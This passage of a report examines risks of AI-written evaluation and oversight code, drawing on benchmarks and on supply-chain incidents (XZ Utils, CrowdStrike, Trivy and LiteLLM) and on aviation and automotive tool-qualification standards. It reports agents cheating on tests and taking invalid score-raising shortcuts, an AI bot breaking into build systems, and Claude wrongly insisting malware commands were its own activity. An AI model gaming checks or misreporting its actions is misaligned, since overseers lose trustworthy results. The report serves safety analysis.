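Some evidence also favours AI review. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier website incidents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed many changes that would otherwise have gone unreviewed because no person would have had time to read them.

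AI reviewers do worse on larger jobs. *ImpossibleBench* tested whether language models could detect cheating in the records of agents that had cheated. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on real software projects. An AI developer's harness or training pipeline is more like those projects than the short problems.

### Evidence from evaluation code

None of these studies were designed to measure how often assistants introduce faults into harnesses, monitors or training pipelines. They cover customer-support software, public Java and Python projects, and short experimental exercises. Results for oversight code could be better, because the people who maintain it are specialists who know what is at stake, or worse, because its faults are harder to notice and it has fewer users to complain about them.

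*BAITBENCH* (2026) is closer to this report's subject because it tests agents on machine-learning tasks. Each task contains an optional shortcut that improves the score without producing a valid solution. Kimi K2.5 took the shortcut least often, in 20.8% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used to debug its evaluation software, took it most often, in 76.1%. Five of the seven agents took it more than half the time. Telling agents that the solution had to be valid lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The benchmark measures how agents behave when they build and score a model, which is part of the work on a training pipeline, but it does not measure the quality of the code they leave for others to use.

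The most direct evidence is a by-product of *ImpossibleBench*, which used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass them. The altered tests are AI-written evaluation code. Because the model might make mistakes, *ImpossibleBench* ran each altered test for the real software projects on both the known correct solution and the original, unsolved code. Both should fail a properly altered test. It removed the tests that either one passed, which were 8.8% of the first version and 3.4% of the second.

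*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study of how rewarding misbehaviour affects models, used the same benchmark and found that many of its altered test files were broken. Some did not compile, and others referred to things that did not exist or lacked a file they needed. Of the 348 tasks from real projects, 54 (16%) were broken in the first version and 66 (19%) in the second. Only one of the 103 short problems was broken in each version.

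The original check could not have caught these broken test files, because a file that doesn't run fails both the correct solution and the unsolved code, just as a good impossible test would. The makers could have caught them by adding a case that should pass, such as a program written to satisfy the altered test.

The error probably also lowered the models' measured cheating rates. An agent would usually fail a task whose test file did not run, and the benchmark counts a failure as not cheating. If agents never passed a broken task, GPT-5's cheating rate of 76% across all tasks would be about 90% on the working ones. That is an upper limit because agents might have repaired some of the files. The published rate may also come from a slightly different set of tasks.

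This is one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model. Some of the faults, such as the missing files, may have arisen when people packaged the benchmark, not when the model wrote the tests. An AI developer could get a better estimate from its existing records by listing the harness bugs its engineers have fixed and noting whether an assistant wrote the code and how long each bug went unnoticed.

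## Three software failures that began in supporting code

The broken test files in *ImpossibleBench* distorted one benchmark's results. Faults in ordinary software's supporting code have done far more damage, and the people who found or repaired them have published detailed accounts. In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in a compression library, and a security company crashed millions of computers with a faulty update to its monitoring software. In 2026, attackers used a security scanner to break into a library that connects programs to AI models.

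Such faults spread through dependencies, which are software that a program needs to run or that its developers use to build and test it. Most programs have many dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, so developers rely on code they have never read and may never have heard of. Suppose a program has 200 dependencies, including indirect ones, and each has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year. If those chances are independent, the program has about an 18% chance of depending on at least one such release that year.

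### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools that volunteers maintain. It includes liblzma, a library that other programs use to compress and decompress data. A fault in a compression library can do more than damage files, though that is probably the worst most people would expect.

Two releases of XZ Utils in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. It targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. Andres Freund, the software engineer who discovered the backdoor, explained how it worked in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He had not finished analysing it, but thought it would probably let an attacker get in or run commands without logging in.

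OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself. But Debian and several other Linux distributions, which package Linux with thousands of programs, modify OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises services. The modified OpenSSH loads a systemd library that depends on liblzma. On those distributions, the login program therefore loaded a compression library it did not need to log anyone in. Someone who reviewed only OpenSSH's original source code would not have found the connection.

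Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files among the project's test data. A compression project has good reason to keep odd-looking files for testing, and people can't read them as they would source code. In the first of the two releases, no test used the two malicious files. Another part of the attack was only in the released packages, not in the public repository. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that a person who looked through the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

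Valgrind, a tool that automatically checks for memory errors, reported problems with the new library, and some configurations crashed. The person who had added the files discussed "fixes" on several mailing lists, and the second release included changes meant to stop the errors. Freund thought it more likely that this person was directly involved than that someone else had taken over their computer. If he was right, Valgrind had detected a real problem, but the attacker was the one explaining it to others.

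Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that logins were using a lot of processing power on computers running Debian's development version. He timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected a problem in Debian's own package, then traced it to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about a month after the first malicious release.

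The damage was small because few distributions had adopted either release by then, most of them only in pre-release versions. But the discovery depended on an engineer's curiosity about a half-second delay. Without that delay, the backdoor might have reached the stable versions that companies install on their servers.

### CrowdStrike

Falcon is security software from CrowdStrike. Its sensor is a program that runs on each customer's computer and monitors it for signs of an attack. Unlike liblzma, the sensor was obviously important. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer.

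On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare services among the affected organisations.

The update consisted of configuration data, not program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon. The company occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, and between releases it sends configuration data that specifies which patterns of behaviour the existing sensor should look for. This lets CrowdStrike respond to a new method of attack without changing the program.

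Each pattern fills in a template, which defines how many fields the pattern has. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

For five months the mismatch did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to read the value.

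Suppose a smaller template has three fields, for the program, the channel and the user, but the sensor supplies only the program and the channel. The pattern "any program, channel 7, any user" works because the sensor does not check the user, but the pattern "any program, channel 7, user Admin" makes the sensor look for a third value that does not exist. In Falcon's case, the sensor read past the end of the list of values into unrelated memory, and Windows crashed.

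One of two new patterns that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July was the first to specify something in the 21st field. The mismatch had by then passed several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the new sensor version | 12 fixed test cases | All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the template | A test pattern that matched any value | The sensor never needed the 21st value |
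| First updates sent to customers | Real patterns on real machines | They also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator | Each new pattern, compared with the template's definition | The definition wrongly promised 21 values |

The Content Validator is oversight code because it is meant to stop faulty updates. It compared the new pattern with the template's definition and correctly found that they matched, but it did not compare the definition with what the sensor supplied. If CrowdStrike had also run the new file on a single Windows machine, the machine would soon have crashed.

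The tests had a weakness similar to that of the `needs_review` tests, which repeated the mistake in the code they were checking. An engineer had chosen the test data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time. This could happen without anyone misunderstanding anything, because a wildcard is a natural choice for a field you aren't interested in.

CrowdStrike also didn't use staged releases for this kind of update, which would have meant sending it to a small group of machines first and checking the results before continuing. If it had started with 1% of the machines that crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added staged releases and now lets customers choose when and where to install such updates.

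New versions of the sensor's code went through much stricter checks than new configuration data did, although either could crash the computer. The checks on code included Microsoft's certification tests for Windows, but CrowdStrike ran those tests with the configuration data that was current at the time, so they could not cover data it sent out later.

The repairs were simple. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a patch that counts a template's inputs when the company builds the sensor, and confirmed that no other template had the wrong number. Getting the computers running again took longer. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before.

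### Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their program. LiteLLM is a free library that lets programs use AI models from different companies. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public source of Python packages.

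The attack began with Trivy. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February 2026 and stole an access token, which works like a password for software. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the missed credentials to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

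The attackers also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a plug-in that runs Trivy on GitHub, so that the labels pointed to malicious code. A developer's build system might have used the same label for years and would now run this code instead. The code collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and then ran the normal scan, so the developer saw the usual report.

The Trivy team noticed the attack after about three hours and began removing the malicious files. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the scanner was exposed for about three hours and the plug-in for about twelve. But the attackers still had access, and they published two more malicious versions on 22 March.

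LiteLLM's build system used the scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the company's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaff, describe three weaknesses that together let the attackers in. The build system had not pinned Trivy to a particular version, it ran all its steps in one shared environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy did not need those credentials, but the compromised version could read them.

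On 24 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appear to have uploaded the versions directly, bypassing the normal build process. The company found no malicious code in the project's main codebase, so, as with XZ Utils, reading the public code would not have revealed the attack.

Dholakia and Jaff say their "present understanding" is that Trivy was the source, while PyPI states the connection as fact. Both fit Aqua Security's account of what the malicious scanner did.

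An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch discovered the malicious LiteLLM package because his laptop froze. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the coding tool Cursor had automatically started a small helper program there. The helper depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so the installer fetched the newest one, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running.

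Without that bug, the malware could have stolen credentials for much longer. The frozen laptop, like the slow logins on Debian, was a side effect the attackers had not intended. Nobody knows how many similar attacks have had no such side effect, so the known cases aren't enough to estimate how often supporting code is compromised.

### Who was affected

Sources disagree on how long the LiteLLM attack lasted. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 in 46 minutes. Neither number is a count of victims, because one company's build system can download the same package many times.

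LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI's longer period would include roughly 260,000 installations. The malicious versions therefore reached a little under half of the systems installing LiteLLM at the time. Most of the others were presumably set to install a specific earlier version. LiteLLM's official packaged server was also safe because it specified its versions.

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from the security company CloudSEK, with more than 430,000 automated build systems affected. That is over three times PyPI's download count, which means many of these systems either shared copies or never installed the malicious versions. CloudSEK describes the figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification.

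Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) of a security breach linked to LiteLLM. Hartman (2026), who tracked the attacks for the SANS Internet Storm Center, lists Mercor as the first confirmed victim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

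The effects of a fault in a vulnerability scanner had thus spread, through a library and a data supplier, to the companies that train the most capable AI models. The known harm is theft of information. There is no public evidence that anyone changed the training data, but an attacker who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to alter them.

CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers had obtained a key to one of the European Commission's cloud accounts through the Trivy scanner itself. They got the key on 19 March, and the first alerts came five days later. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service. The websites stayed online, and nobody had tampered with them.

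In August 2026, Australian police arrested two men they believe to be members of TeamPCP, the group blamed for these attacks. Otto (2026) reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* that the wider campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations. Krebs (2026) explains in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* how the group moved from one developer to the next. It put malware into one tool, stole credentials from programmers who used it, and published malicious versions of those programmers' own tools.

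### Ranking the components by their function

The AI Act's tiers would not have applied to any of the faulty components, because none was an AI system. (Falcon does use AI models, but the fault was elsewhere in the sensor.) A framework that ranked all software by its function would probably have treated the components as follows:

| Component | Attack or accident | Fault | Likely rank by function |
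|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Attack | Introduced into the login program | Low, because it compresses files |
| Falcon | Accident | Introduced into the sensor, then missed by the tests and the validator | High for the sensor, less clear for its configuration data |
| Trivy | Attack | Introduced into the build systems that ran it | Medium, because it reports vulnerabilities |
| LiteLLM | Attack | Introduced into programs that installed it | Low, because it passes requests to AI models |

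Only Falcon would clearly have ranked high. That would have helped only if the strict rules had also covered Falcon's configuration data, which CrowdStrike had treated as less risky than code.

Trivy is harder to rank, because the harm in March 2026 depended on what the scanner could reach, not on how well it found vulnerabilities. In LiteLLM's build system, a malicious version could reach the keys for publishing a package with millions of users. On an isolated computer without credentials, the same version would have had little to steal. A regulator ranking Trivy by its function would probably ask what happens if it misses a vulnerability. That question is sensible, but a ranking based on it would put both installations in the same tier.

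Access also explains why XZ Utils mattered. On some distributions, its library liblzma ran inside the login program with that program's privileges, but this did not happen on systems with an unmodified OpenSSH. To rank the library correctly, someone would have had to trace the dependencies separately for each distribution. The US government defines critical software by its privileges and access as well as its function.

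But if every tool is rated as high as the riskiest system that depends on it, almost everything soon ends up in the highest tier. Willison mentions 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and if even one were critical, LiteLLM would be too. Popular coding assistants raise the same problem.

LiteLLM's response avoids this problem by changing how the company uses Trivy, rather than treating Trivy itself as more dangerous. The company decided to run its security scans separately from publishing and to replace its permanent credentials with short-lived ones, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing keys. Other Trivy users who have no valuable credentials where the scanner can read them don't need to do the same.

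Hackers attacked LiteLLM again in October 2026. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval is a good safeguard only if an attacker can't also obtain that person's credentials.

### What waiting would have prevented

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing a new version of a package. Anyone who had waited three days would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were gone within hours. Aqua Security's own paid products similarly avoided the malicious release of Trivy, because they use an older copy and the company reviews new code before adding it.

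The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for about a month, so waiting three days would not have helped, though the slower schedule of the stable Linux distributions did. A wait based on release dates might not have protected users of the Trivy plug-in, because the attackers had attached old version labels to new code. Those users needed to specify the exact code they wanted by its digital fingerprint, which software can check.

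Waiting also delays fixes for known vulnerabilities. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine waiting with a vulnerability scanner, so they can install urgent fixes immediately. This is good advice, even though the attackers got into LiteLLM through a vulnerability scanner.

All these delays work because somebody else runs the new version first. Andres Freund noticed the slow logins on Debian's development version before companies installed the library on their servers. A staged release deliberately gives the new version to a small group of customers first. But code that an assistant writes for one company's evaluation harness has no earlier users, so nobody else would find a fault in it however long the company waited.

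### Whether AI-written code played a part

There is no sign that a coding assistant caused any of the faults. An attacker created the backdoor in XZ Utils and most likely spent weeks hiding it and explaining away its symptoms. CrowdStrike says detection engineers wrote the patterns in its updates, and it distinguishes those patterns from Falcon's AI models. It does not identify who wrote the sensor code with the missing value. LiteLLM's weaknesses were ordinary ones, such as permanent credentials in a shared environment.

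AI may have helped the attackers, however. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes an account that broke into five of seven software projects in late February, including Trivy. Its profile presented it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but anyone can write that, and it is unclear how the account was connected to TeamPCP. Still, Aqua Security regards the February theft as the first stage of the March attack, so an AI agent may have carried out that stage.

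The FutureSearch engineer also guessed that an AI had written the malware, because the bug that froze his laptop was so careless. If he was right, the best-documented effect of AI-written code in this episode was to expose the attack.

AI also helped the defence. The engineer asked Claude to investigate, and at first it insisted that the suspicious commands were its own normal activity. He didn't believe this and kept asking. If he had accepted that answer, the malware would have stayed on the laptop. Claude then found the malicious package in a folder where he says he would never have looked, and two minutes later it reproduced the malware's behaviour in an isolated environment.

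### How far coding assistants are similar

The most obvious similarity is that in both cases the product depends on a component that its description leaves out. An employer that buys a CV-screening system can't tell which parts of its monitoring software an AI assistant wrote, just as the administrator of a Debian server had no particular reason to know that logins depended on a compression library.

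People also tend to trust routine updates. The European Commission received the malicious scanner "through normal software update channels", according to CERT-EU. Coding assistants are routinely updated too, so an engineer who carefully checked an assistant's work in spring may have a different model writing monitors in autumn. The new model is usually better, but the earlier check provides little evidence about its work.

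Coding agents can also have the kind of access that made Trivy dangerous. An agent that works with an engineer's permissions may be able to read credentials it doesn't need for its task. Separating the steps of a build system, as LiteLLM decided to do, would limit the damage from a faulty or misaligned agent as it would from a compromised scanner.

The comparison is also weaker because two of the three incidents were deliberate attacks, and the attackers put their code where people were unlikely to look. The malicious parts of XZ Utils were in unreadable files and release packages, and the malicious LiteLLM code never went through the public codebase. An assistant's output is normally readable text that a colleague can review before anyone runs it, so a careful reviewer would have a much better chance of catching its mistakes.

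That advantage depends on someone doing the review, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes. CrowdStrike's accident is also the closest of the three to an unintentional mistake by an assistant. Anyone who had compared the template's definition with the sensor's code could have seen that the definition had 21 fields and the code had only 20 values. The engineers didn't make that comparison for five months, and their tests and validator didn't catch the mismatch.

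Another difference is scale. CrowdStrike sent the same file to millions of machines, which crashed for the same reason on the same day. A coding assistant writes new code for each request, so its mistakes vary and take effect at different times. Even if a model often makes one particular mistake, that mistake is unlikely to crash every customer's systems at once.

This variety makes the mistakes harder to trace afterwards. LiteLLM could tell its users to look for two version numbers, which takes a single command, and could confirm that 20 earlier releases were clean. If the maker of a coding assistant discovered that one of its models tended to write monitors that skip incomplete records, it could warn its customers, but they would have no version number to search for in the finished code. Only customers that had recorded which model wrote which files would know where to look.

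## How aviation, car and industrial safety standards rank tools

*IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation for safety engineers, explains that the industrial standard of that name requires manufacturers of industrial safety equipment to record which tools generated parts of their software or tested it. Most companies that use a coding assistant couldn't list the files that a particular model wrote.

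Such rules exist because a faulty tool can damage a product without being part of it. The usual example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into instructions that a processor can run. An aircraft doesn't carry the compiler that translated its flight-control software, but a bug in the compiler could put a wrong instruction into that software. The AI Act's definition of a safety component would leave the compiler out because it isn't part of the aircraft, whereas safety engineers rank it by what its errors could do to the aircraft.

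*Tool qualification* means showing that engineers can rely on a development or test tool for a given use. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a maker of testing tools, quotes its purpose from the aviation software standard DO-178C, which is to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

### Three classes in IEC 61508

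IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. Its current edition, from 2010, puts the tools that engineers use during development into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can get into the safety system's running code, even indirectly. An ordinary text editor is a T1 tool.
- T2 tools help engineers test or check the design or the code. An error in a T2 tool can leave a defect undiscovered but can't create one. Examples are static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in a program without running it, and programs that generate test harnesses.
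- T3 tools produce output that can become part of the running code, as a compiler does.

T2 tools can therefore miss a fault, and T3 tools can introduce one. A coding assistant could belong to any of the classes, depending on what it writes. An assistant that writes an evaluation harness almost exactly matches the standard's example of a T2 tool. One that writes a filter to block dangerous requests is a T3 tool, because the filter runs alongside the model. One that writes reward code is probably T3 too, because the class includes indirect contributions and rewards shape the finished model.

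Engineers must justify their choice of tools, and for a T3 tool they need evidence that it conforms to its specification. They must also qualify each new version. EL-Sayed criticises the scheme because these demands don't become stricter as the safety system becomes more critical, and because nobody has to analyse what a tool's errors could do. For instance, a program that stores a project's requirements is a T1 tool, so it needs no qualification. But if it lost the requirement that a valve must close within two seconds, the engineers might never build that feature.

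A third edition of the standard is close but not yet on sale. Voting on it ended on 13 November 2026, according to the standard's catalogue entry from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026). The new edition has an annex with new requirements for development tools, and a draft marks this annex as binding (IEC, 2025).

In the version that EL-Sayed presented in 2024, a tool needs one of four levels of evidence, depending on what it does, how critical the safety function is, and whether engineers would detect its errors. A code generator for the most critical functions needs level 4 if nobody would detect its errors, but only level 1 if engineers would find them by checking its output directly. For the least critical functions, the same direct check removes the requirement. The final text may differ in details.

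### Impact and detection in ISO 26262

Carmakers already rank tools in much the same way. Under their standard, ISO 26262, they rate each use of a tool on two scales. *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, defines both.

*Tool impact* is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunction could not introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or leave one undetected. It is TI2 in all other cases. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if they have high confidence that they would prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Together the two ratings determine the *tool confidence level*, or TCL, which Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* sets out in full:

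| | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: all other cases | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the maker developed the tool, tests of the tool, and development of the tool under a safety standard. How strongly it recommends each one depends on the safety level of the car function, as itemis' *Tool qualification* explains.

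On both scales, the strictest rating covers "all other cases." A carmaker that hasn't considered a tool's effects therefore has to rate it TI2 and TD3, which makes it TCL3. The AI Act has the opposite default, because an unlisted use is minimal risk.

### Three criteria and five levels in aviation

DO-178C grades an aircraft's software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. A companion document, DO-330, contains the rules for qualifying tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts both as a way to meet its requirements, though not the only way. A tool's qualification level (TQL) depends on the software's level and on three criteria. TQL-1 is the most demanding.

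| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: fail to detect an error, when engineers also use its result to justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: fail to detect an error, with no other work cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

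Suppose a tool searches flight software for places where the program might divide by zero. If engineers use it only to avoid searching by hand, it meets criterion 3. If they also skip some of their tests because the tool finds nothing, it meets criterion 2, because those tests might have caught an error that the tool missed.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the tool rules, explains the extra work TQL-4 involves compared with TQL-5. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, some detail about its architecture, and verification that it meets its requirements. If the tool's supplier can't provide this material, the engineers can compile what is missing themselves, or settle for TQL-5 and continue running the tests they had hoped to skip.

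Under the aviation rules, the user of a tool decides which level applies, writes down what the tool has to do, and tests it where it will run. The developer supplies evidence about how it built the tool. Under the AI Act, the company selling the CV-screening system had no clear right to such evidence from the maker of its coding assistant. DO-330 doesn't give users a legal right to it either, but a supplier that refuses to provide it makes its tool less useful to them.

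Pothon adds that the committee behind DO-330 wanted other industries to be able to use it. An industry would have to adopt the document, define its own criteria and decide which level each criterion requires. AI regulators could in principle do the same.

### An evaluation harness under ISO 26262

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. The model attacks a simulated network and passes a task if it finds a password on a locked server and reports it. A coding assistant writes the grader, which looks for the password on the last line of the model's answer. In a tenth of its successful attempts, the model adds a closing remark after the password, so the grader records a failure.

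ISO 26262 doesn't apply to AI developers, so this is only an analogy, in which the decision to release the model takes the place of a safety function in a car. The assistant's impact is TI2 because its mistake could make a dangerous model look safe. It would have been TI1 if the assistant had only drawn a logo for the results page.

The detection rating depends on what the developer does with the assistant's code:

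| Check on the harness | Error detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| The team runs the harness and accepts the scores | TD3 | TCL3 |
| An engineer reads the code and runs tests that the assistant wrote | TD2 at best | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| A second engineer, who has not seen the code, runs known successes and failures through the harness and reads a sample of the model's failed attempts | TD1, if the sample is large enough | TCL1 |

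The middle row is "at best" TD2 because even advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The assistant's tests may also repeat its misunderstanding by putting the password on the last line every time.

In the bottom row, the chance of finding the fault depends on the number of examples. If the known successes resemble the model's real answers, each has a 10% chance of including a closing remark. Five examples would reveal the fault about 41% of the time, and 40 would reveal it more than 98% of the time. The definitions of TD1 and TD2 don't give a percentage at which medium confidence becomes high. The developer would make that judgement, and could avoid the work of qualification by choosing TD1. An aircraft manufacturer has less freedom because it submits its plans and results to the FAA's certification office.

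The assistant is the same in all three rows. It could be at TCL3 for the grader and TCL1 for the logo at the same time, regardless of how many other customers it has. Moving coding assistants into a higher tier of the AI Act would not have the advantage of distinguishing between these uses.

Aviation's criteria would give a different result for the harness. Pothon's examples for criterion 3 include a tool that turns descriptions of tests into test procedures, so an assistant that wrote a harness would probably need only TQL-5, even for level A software. If the assistant wrote a filter that ran with the model, it would need TQL-1.

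Aviation can treat missed faults this mildly because DO-178C requires several separate checks, so a later check may catch a fault that an earlier one missed. AI developers have fewer such checks. They don't write a model's behaviour line by line from a specification, so they can't check the finished model against one and depend more on tests. ISO 26262, which puts both introduced and missed faults in TI2, is therefore a better guide for oversight code. Aviation's criterion 2 is still a useful warning for a company that drops human review of a change because an AI reviewer approved it.

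### The US definition of critical software

The US government tried to rank software by its access to other systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 (May 2021) required the standards agency NIST to define critical software. The White House budget office (OMB) put the definition into effect for federal agencies with its memo *Protecting Critical Software Through Enhanced Security Measures* (2021).

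Software is critical if any of its components meets at least one of five criteria: it runs with elevated privileges or manages them, has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, performs a function critical to trust, or operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. A coding agent that runs commands with an engineer's permissions could well qualify.

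A program is also critical if it directly depends on a component with one of these attributes. Read literally, though, the definition doesn't make a component critical just because a privileged program uses it. In the XZ Utils case, it would have made the privileged login program critical but not the compression library that contained the backdoor.

OMB planned to introduce the security measures in phases. The first phase covered software that agencies ran on their own premises, including several kinds of monitoring software and endpoint security, the category that includes Falcon. OMB left cloud-based software and software development tools, such as programs for testing and packaging code, to a later phase. Most coding assistants are cloud-based software development tools.

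The cybersecurity agency CISA was to decide what each later phase would include and to publish a list of critical categories. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (April 2024), an audit for Congress, recommended that CISA issue the list, which was still missing almost three years after the memo. FedScoop reported that a CISA official had told the auditors the agency worried about how other agencies and private industry would interpret the list. GAO's web page for the audit lists the recommendation as open.

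In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew two related memos that had required agencies to collect statements from suppliers about their secure development practices. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called those processes "unproven and burdensome" and let agencies choose their own. It did not mention the 2021 memo, so that memo seems to remain in force, but there is no sign that the phase for development tools ever began.

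That phase would have helped with only part of the problem. The measures are meant to keep intruders out of critical software, keep it up to date and help agencies respond to attacks. They might have made a stolen password less useful to the attackers who used Trivy, but they include no test of whether the code a tool writes is correct.

### The case against qualifying a language model

Engineers developed tool qualification for compilers and similar programs, which behave the same way every time. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that checks software mathematically, argues that all three standards assume a verification tool will always give the same output for the same input. A language model may not, even with the same settings.

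Models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn this off, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out that the results may still vary, partly because a server processes requests in groups whose make-up keeps changing. The grouping can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding can make the total depend on that order. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the program it is writing may then differ.

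Inconsistent output is a serious problem for a language model that acts as a monitor, because it could flag a session one day and pass an identical one the next. It matters less when an assistant writes code, because the finished code stays the same even if the assistant would write it differently another time. Human programmers also don't write the same program twice, and the standards deal with that by having others check the program.

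The standards also require evidence that a tool meets its specification. Even perfect repeatability would not provide this, since a model could repeat the same mistake every time. A compiler's specification includes the definition of its programming language, but a coding assistant has to carry out whatever its users ask for in ordinary English. It is hard to see how anyone could write the complete description that TQL-4 requires for such a tool.

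A tool can also qualify under ISO 26262 through a long record of use. EL-Sayed's figure for the safety software itself suggests how long that record might have to be. Engineers need about three million hours of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million hours on average. A coding assistant used by 100,000 people for six hours a day would reach three million hours in five days, but those hours would include many mistakes, some of them unnoticed.

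*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that engineers must also requalify each new version of a tool, which is slow and expensive, though it gives no figures. If qualification took four months and the maker released a new model every two, engineers would always be two models behind. The FAA does let manufacturers analyse what has changed and verify a tool again, instead of starting over, if they qualified it under the previous version of DO-178. That analysis might show that a compiler update affected only one function, but nobody could be confident that any of a language model's behaviour had stayed the same after retraining.

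### Verifying the output instead

Engineers don't have to qualify a tool if they verify what it produces. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that DO-178C requires qualification when an organisation relies on a tool's output without full manual verification. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aircraft software, describes the rule the same way. The TD1 rating has a similar effect for cars. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore use a coding assistant today if it checks the code as thoroughly as it would check a new employee's.

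*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* supports this approach as long as a model's output is only a proposal. Variation in the output may then do no immediate harm, but the risk grows when an agent changes files, dependencies or outside systems itself, because later steps build on those changes. For example, an agent might edit a live evaluation harness and run it before anyone has reviewed the edit.

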